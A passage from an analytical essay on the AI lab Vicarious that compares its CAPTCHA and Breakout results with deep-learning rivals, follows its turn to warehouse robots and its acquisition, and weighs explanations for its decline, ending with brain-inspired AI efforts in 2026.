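Vicarious released its CAPTCHA images and a version of its code, so outsiders could finally make a direct comparison. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed used the reCAPTCHA set, which had 500 training images and 5,000 test images. They trained their networks on 475 of the training images and used the other 25 to check progress.

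| Reader | Extra distorted copies in training | Capitals had to match | Whole strings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCN | Yes | No | 33.4% |
| People | – | No | 12.6% |
| Network, 8 blocks | No | Yes | 21.70% |
| Network, 8 blocks | Yes | Yes | 12.86% |
| Network, 16 blocks | Yes | Yes | 12.30% |

RCN misread about 1,670 of the 5,000 strings, and the best network misread about 615. RCN's 66.6 per cent accuracy is for whole strings. It misread only 5.7 per cent of individual characters, so treating 66.6 per cent as its accuracy per character would badly underrate it.

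The comparison favoured RCN, which was not penalised for confusing capital and small letters and worked from images at twice the resolution. Under a stricter scoring rule than RCN's, the network built by Yousef and colleagues seems to have matched human performance. They say that it surpassed people, but its lead of 0.3 percentage points amounts to 15 images, which is within the range of chance.

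Yousef and colleagues made distorted copies of their training images by stretching and warping them at random and sometimes inverting the colours, while keeping the correct answer the same. This trains the network to recognise a bent or white-on-black "k" as a "k". The copies matter to the argument about built-in structure because RCN's designers had put similar knowledge into its architecture. However, the network beat RCN even without the copies, so they can't account for the whole result.

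This badly damages the claim that deep learning needs vastly more data for this task, because fewer than 500 labelled strings were enough to beat RCN's published score. RCN may still have learned from fewer individual letters, if Phoenix's figure of ten examples per letter also applied to the later tests. The comparison was also between a network trained for one style and a model that Vicarious had used on four. Vicarious claimed up to 90 per cent for a specialised RCN, which would be competitive, but the company didn't specify the style in its summary.

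Yousef and colleagues did not test two other claims for RCN, since they neither changed the spacing of the letters nor had their network find the hidden parts of an object. When George and colleagues defended the choice of CAPTCHAs in 2020, they stressed that people can solve a new style without training on it. Testing a network on the style it was trained on does not show whether it can do this.

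### Schema Networks and the altered Breakout games

Vicarious had better results against deep learning in the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a program that had learned the ordinary game could play altered versions without further training.

A schema is a learned rule about cause and effect, such as "if the ball touches a brick of this colour, the score goes up". Each rule has preconditions, and the system predicts an event if all the preconditions of at least one rule hold:

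event = (A and B) or (C and D and E) or …

The program adds rules one at a time. Each new rule must make no false predictions on the data and explain some events that the earlier rules missed. To choose its moves, the program picks a reward that looks reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. If the bricks move, the rules stay the same, so the program only has to make a new plan.

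The main rival was A3C, a deep reinforcement-learning method from DeepMind, which learns directly which action to take. Kansky and colleagues reported these average scores:

| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, with object information | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
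| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |
| Good bricks on one side, bad on the other | −3.80 | 1.55 | 5.77 |

Schema Networks received a list of objects' parts, labelled by type and position, so they did not have to find objects in the pixels. Kansky and colleagues gave one version of A3C the same information as extra layers of the image. The comparison would have been seriously flawed if the rivals had seen only the screen. The extra information helped A3C a lot with the raised paddle and the juggling, but hardly at all with the wall or the moving target. Knowing where the objects were was therefore not enough by itself. A3C still had to learn how to use the information, which came in a form that suited Schema Networks better.

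In the first four games, A3C's scores average its best two training attempts out of five, while Schema Networks' scores average all five. A3C also trained on twice as many frames. Both choices favored A3C. But Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game it trained on, so the table doesn't show how much worse it did when the game changed. The result for good and bad bricks is also weaker than the rest, because scores varied so much from one game to the next that the two systems' ranges overlap.

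In a separate test, they compared Schema Networks with Progressive Networks, another DeepMind method, designed to carry learning from one task to the next. After training on ordinary Breakout, Progressive Networks needed many more frames to learn the version with a wall, while Schema Networks played it immediately.

This is good evidence that a model of causes transfers better than learned responses, at least in a world like Breakout, where the same action in the same situation always had the same result and the program had exact information about what was on the screen. The learning method depended on these conditions because it could not handle contradictory examples. Kansky and colleagues left continuous and unpredictable worlds to future work.

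### How the press introduced the three companies

Early stories about Vicarious reported a result that nobody could check. The BBC's headline, *Captcha test 'cracked' by US firm Vicarious*, put cautious quotation marks around the claim. After the funding round of March 2014, coverage focused on the investors. The Register's headline, *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014), referred to three of them, including Kutcher, who had played Jobs in a film. The Washington Times (2014) also called the company secretive, and quoted Phoenix's hope for a computer that thinks like a person, "Except it doesn't have to eat or sleep." Two years later, the headline of High's interview still identified Vicarious by its backers.

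Mangalindan's January 2015 article opened with *Her*, a film about software that thinks and talks much like a person. Mangalindan reported that the company's AI could now "imagine" objects and shapes as well as recognise them, and mentioned robots that might one day treat Ebola patients, while conceding that this was far off. The word "imagine" was based on RCN's ability to generate images, but a reader reminded of *Her* would probably picture something grander than a program drawing shapes. Phoenix had been more modest in February 2014, saying "We don't have the perception problem solved" at a time when some of the program's drawings still came out distorted.

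Newspapers that month also introduced DeepMind to readers as a secretive start-up whose computers played video games. Its later fame also came from games. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in a public match. Reporters could see who had won without understanding the program or trusting the company's account of it.

OpenAI's launch in December 2015 was closer to the Vicarious stories of 2014. OpenAI had no results yet, but reporters could write about its famous backers, very large funding, public mission and promise to publish its research.

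## Why Vicarious lost prominence: the competing explanations

For its first few years, Vicarious only did research. George told the Modern CTO Podcast that the company was then six friends who wanted to build general intelligence. Phoenix told ZDNet that any products would be a side effect of the research and would not drive it. By March 2020, Vicarious designed, installed and ran robots for other businesses and called itself a "full-service robotic integrator". It announced that month that its first lines of robots were in use at several North American companies.

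### From research lab to robot supplier

The best-documented job for these robots was kitting, picking assorted products out of bins and packing them into boxes. Industrial robots are usually priced on the assumption that they will work for 17.5 years, which doesn't suit a firm that changes its products every season. Vicarious instead charged for each piece the robots handled, with no upfront fee, and called this "robots as a service".

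Vicarious' *Providing 3PLs With A Competitive Edge* (2020) describes its work for Pitney Bowes, a logistics company that packed subscription boxes. The robots had to handle about 15 new products and 200 different combinations each month, and the cost per unit fell by about 35 per cent within a few months. Case Mason, a contract packager, used the robots for more than 500,000 boxes of Sephora cosmetics. Vicarious (2021) reported that they cut its kitting costs by 25 per cent and its labour hours by 80 per cent. These figures, which Vicarious published about its showcase customers, suggest that the robots did useful work, but they don't show whether Vicarious made money from it.

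In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics software company within Alphabet, announced that it would buy the Vicarious business. Phoenix went to Intrinsic with a team of engineers and business staff, while George and a smaller team joined DeepMind's researchers. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) reported that the companies did not disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell whether the investors got their money back. Clark, in *Import AI 293*, found it slightly strange to split up a lab that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. But the robot business and the long-term research had already become quite separate.

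OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the three leading AI developers in late 2026. DeepMind, which merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab, in 2023 and now makes the Gemini models, has had a difficult year. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis announced that he would move from chief executive to chairman, leaving Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the 2013 Atari paper, in charge. Several senior researchers announced the same day that they were leaving. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) reports that employees saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Earlier in the year, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* had ranked Google a distant third in the race to AGI.

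### Whether robotics absorbed the research

George gave two reasons for choosing robotics. Smarter algorithms would let robots do more jobs, so progress in research should also help the business. A robot also has to act on the physical world, which George considered essential to intelligence. Even packing objects into a box, which a five-year-old can do, requires a robot to have good perception, some idea of how objects move when poked, and precise control.

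In the same interview, though, George explained why research and business had to be kept apart. A warehouse robot must work around the clock with very few failures and a strict time limit for each pick, so the most sophisticated algorithm is often the wrong one to install. He said that forcing a research project into a product "never works", and that some of the company's projects were three years from any application. Better theories of intelligence therefore did little for the company's immediate customers, whose problems were often about speed and reliability.

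The business also needed a lot of skilled labour. In PYMNTS's *Vicarious*, Phoenix compared buying a robot to buying a computer in 1965, when a custom engineering firm had to build the whole thing. Vicarious wanted to end the need for custom engineering, but it still designed a new workflow for Pitney Bowes and kept technical advisers on site. Customers paid nothing up front, so someone also had to finance the equipment before it earned anything. Some of the money Vicarious raised from 2017 onwards probably went on such costs, so its total funding overstates what it could spend on AGI.

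Vicarious continued its research after turning to robotics. George said in 2020 that the Recursive Cortical Network was proving useful in many of the company's robot tasks, and by then his team had also built a system that learned concepts from pictures. The turn to robotics may have been as much a result of the company's difficulties as a cause of them, since a lab with a breakthrough on the scale of AlphaGo would have had other ways to raise money.

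Numenta shared Vicarious's interest in the neocortex and had no comparable robot business, but it stayed small too. OpenAI did the opposite of Vicarious and gave up its robotics team by 2021 to concentrate on other work. Robotics probably made it harder for Vicarious to change direction late on, but it doesn't explain why the company needed a new direction by 2017.

### Secrecy and credibility

Vicarious took four years to publish a paper on its CAPTCHA result. It measured its progress partly with its own data sets and metrics, and didn't routinely report that progress to outsiders. In early 2014, a researcher choosing an employer could read DeepMind's Atari paper but no paper on Vicarious's best-known result.

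Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so Vicarious's limited publishing probably lost it some recruits. This is an inference from how research careers work, and testimony from people who turned the company down would be much better evidence.

George attributed much of the scepticism to a bandwagon effect. As an example, he said the press office of *Science* had announced the RCN paper as a new deep-learning model, although the paper's whole argument was that RCN was something else. His complaint about the press office is fair, but it doesn't answer the more specific criticisms.

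Secrecy did not deter investors. Vicarious raised its $40 million round five months after LeCun's attack, and most of its money came after that. DeepMind was also secretive before Google bought it. Numenta shared its software and had a public mailing list to discuss it, but this openness did not make it very prominent. OpenAI began with a promise to publish and became less open as it grew.

Secrecy seems to have been a minor cause of Vicarious's loss of prominence. DeepMind had a public Go match and OpenAI had a chatbot that anyone could use, so people could judge their results for themselves. Even if Vicarious had published everything it had in 2014, it would have had no comparable result.

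### Whether the money came before the results

Vicarious raised $250 million over its lifetime, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. Microsoft invested four times as much, $1 billion, in OpenAI in 2019. Google didn't announce what it paid for DeepMind in January 2014, but press reports ranged from about $400 million to $650 million.

Google's spending after the acquisition is a better measure of DeepMind's resources than the purchase price, which went to shareholders. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018 alone, more than twice what Vicarious raised in twelve years.

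At both DeepMind and OpenAI, a promising result attracted money, which paid for a much bigger result. DeepMind published its Atari paper in December 2013, while it was still a start-up, and Google bought it the next month. Hassabis has said that Facebook, now Meta, made a higher offer, according to Fortune. AlphaGo followed two years later, using Google's computers. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, Microsoft invested that July, and OpenAI then trained the far larger GPT-3 on Microsoft's machines.

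Vicarious also attracted money with a promising result, since the CAPTCHA announcement came shortly before its $40 million round. But its 2017 research results did not lead to an investment close to the size of Google's or Microsoft's, and the $50 million it raised that year was for robots. Lack of money is also a weak explanation for the early years. A company of six people doesn't need hundreds of millions of dollars, and DeepMind's Atari paper had only seven authors, although the company was much larger.

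OpenAI's history makes it harder to believe that Vicarious lost prominence simply because it had less money. OpenAI started five years after Vicarious and had produced GPT-2 before Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. It had wealthy donors from the beginning, but the funding gap became enormous only after OpenAI had work worth scaling up.

Google's money let DeepMind change course and stay near the front of the field. DeepMind had put most of its early effort into reinforcement learning. *Transformer* describes how it and Google Brain had to scramble to catch up after OpenAI worked out how to scale and sell language models built on the Transformer, a design that Google researchers had invented. Vicarious had no parent company to fund a similar change until it was too late to make a difference.

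The funding explanation assumes that Vicarious's method would have improved with more spending. OpenAI had measurements showing how much a language model would improve with more computing power. Vicarious had no equivalent for its Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), and ten times the budget might have made RCN only somewhat better at reading distorted letters.

### Whether built-in structure was the wrong bet

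Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) offers a general reason to expect Vicarious's approach to lose. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress then slows, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes the program.

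The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Vision researchers once built edges and simple solid shapes into their programs, but later deep networks had little built in beyond convolution and a few related assumptions. Sutton adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method, which makes it harder to use more computing power.

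RCN fits this description closely. It had contours and surfaces built in, and it performed well with little training data. Deep learning then beat its published score on Vicarious's own CAPTCHA images, and was later applied to language and many other tasks that RCN could not attempt.

George could reply that Sutton is mainly criticising knowledge about particular problems, such as chess strategy, whereas Vicarious was looking for assumptions that would suit all the senses. That difference is real, because Sutton wants general learning methods. But Vicarious's assumptions about contours and surfaces are specific to vision, and the company had not shown that the same model could handle speech or text. Its best evidence for built-in structure came from the altered Breakout games, where Schema Networks received the objects as input and didn't have to detect them.

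DeepMind's history rules out the broadest version of this explanation, that taking ideas from the brain was itself the mistake. Its founders borrowed freely from neuroscience, such as for DQN's replay of stored experiences, but they put those ideas into networks that learned most of their own representations. If Vicarious made a scientific mistake, it was fixing too much of the representation in advance.

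Numenta's failure to grow fits the same explanation, but it adds less support than it appears to because the two companies are not really independent tests. George helped to found both and took many of the same ideas from one to the other.

The scaling of large language models can't have caused Vicarious's turn to robotics, because the company was already pitching robots to investors in 2017, three years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. Deep learning's success at recognising images, which became obvious from 2012, may well have contributed, because it removed much of the demand for a new theory of vision.

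Deep learning gave much better returns than methods like RCN on the money and effort spent in the 2010s. But few people worked on such methods, so it is unclear how far they could go.

### The case that the approach was early

George has returned to the brain-inspired approach with a much larger budget. In February 2026 he left Google DeepMind to become head of AI at the Astera Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, his former colleague at Vicarious, went with him. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits more than $1 billion to the work over the next decade. That is about $100 million a year, nearly five times Vicarious's average.

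Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, argues that brain-inspired research is "underexplored relative to its potential". Companies put most of their money into scaling Transformers, which he thinks could trap the field in a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better solution exists further away. The brain shows that a better solution exists, because it learns from few examples, keeps learning throughout life and uses very little power. McCaleb also thinks more brain-like systems could be easier to align with human values.

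George's team will study how a system can keep adapting to a changing world and identify which of many actions led to a rare reward. Lázaro-Gredilla will lead work on models of the world that support long-term planning. They will work alongside neuroscientists under Doris Tsao, Astera's chief scientist. The hope is that discoveries about the brain will lead to new designs, and that problems with those designs will help researchers think of new experiments.

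McCaleb's criticism of how much data current AI needs is stronger than his criticism of its planning. He writes that it can't handle long-range planning, but Transformer describes today's language models as capable of many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. On data, Transformer's author passed a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. This comparison somewhat understates the human's experience, since a teenager has spent many years seeing and moving before the first driving lesson.

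The claim of neglect is also less true than it was. World Labs, which builds models of the physical world, and LeCun's new company AMI Labs each raised about $1 billion in 2026. So did Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research. Their funding shows that informed people doubt language models are enough, and Hassabis gives roughly even odds that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. But these companies mostly want better ways to train large networks, so their funding is little evidence that Vicarious had the right alternative.

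Flourish is closer to Vicarious in spirit. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded it in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the round came from Bezos, who also backed Vicarious in 2014. Flourish plans to examine brain tissue with electron microscopes and hopes for a breakthrough within five years. It wants its AI to run on 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop uses. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) notes that Flourish has not yet shown a working system that meets these goals.

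George looked for a few computational principles in what neuroscientists already knew, whereas Flourish is starting by mapping neurons and their connections. If Flourish succeeds, that will be good evidence for using the brain as a guide, but not necessarily for RCN. The investment in Flourish proves little about the science, as Bezos's earlier investment in Vicarious shows.

The argument that Vicarious was early is in some tension with the argument that it was too poor. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that a system built on it would need very little computing power to train. If he is right, Vicarious lost because its researchers, though good, did not find that core in twelve years, rather than because it lacked computers.

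Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would have found such a thing by now. Neural networks are the best precedent for an idea that took decades to succeed. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early version, in the late 1950s. By 1971 most researchers preferred hand-written rules, but neural networks now underlie every large language model. An unfashionable idea can therefore be right, though most are never revived.

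Astera's *Neuro-AI* proposes to measure progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI. This test is harder than a CAPTCHA was in 2013 because the systems Astera has to beat are also improving.
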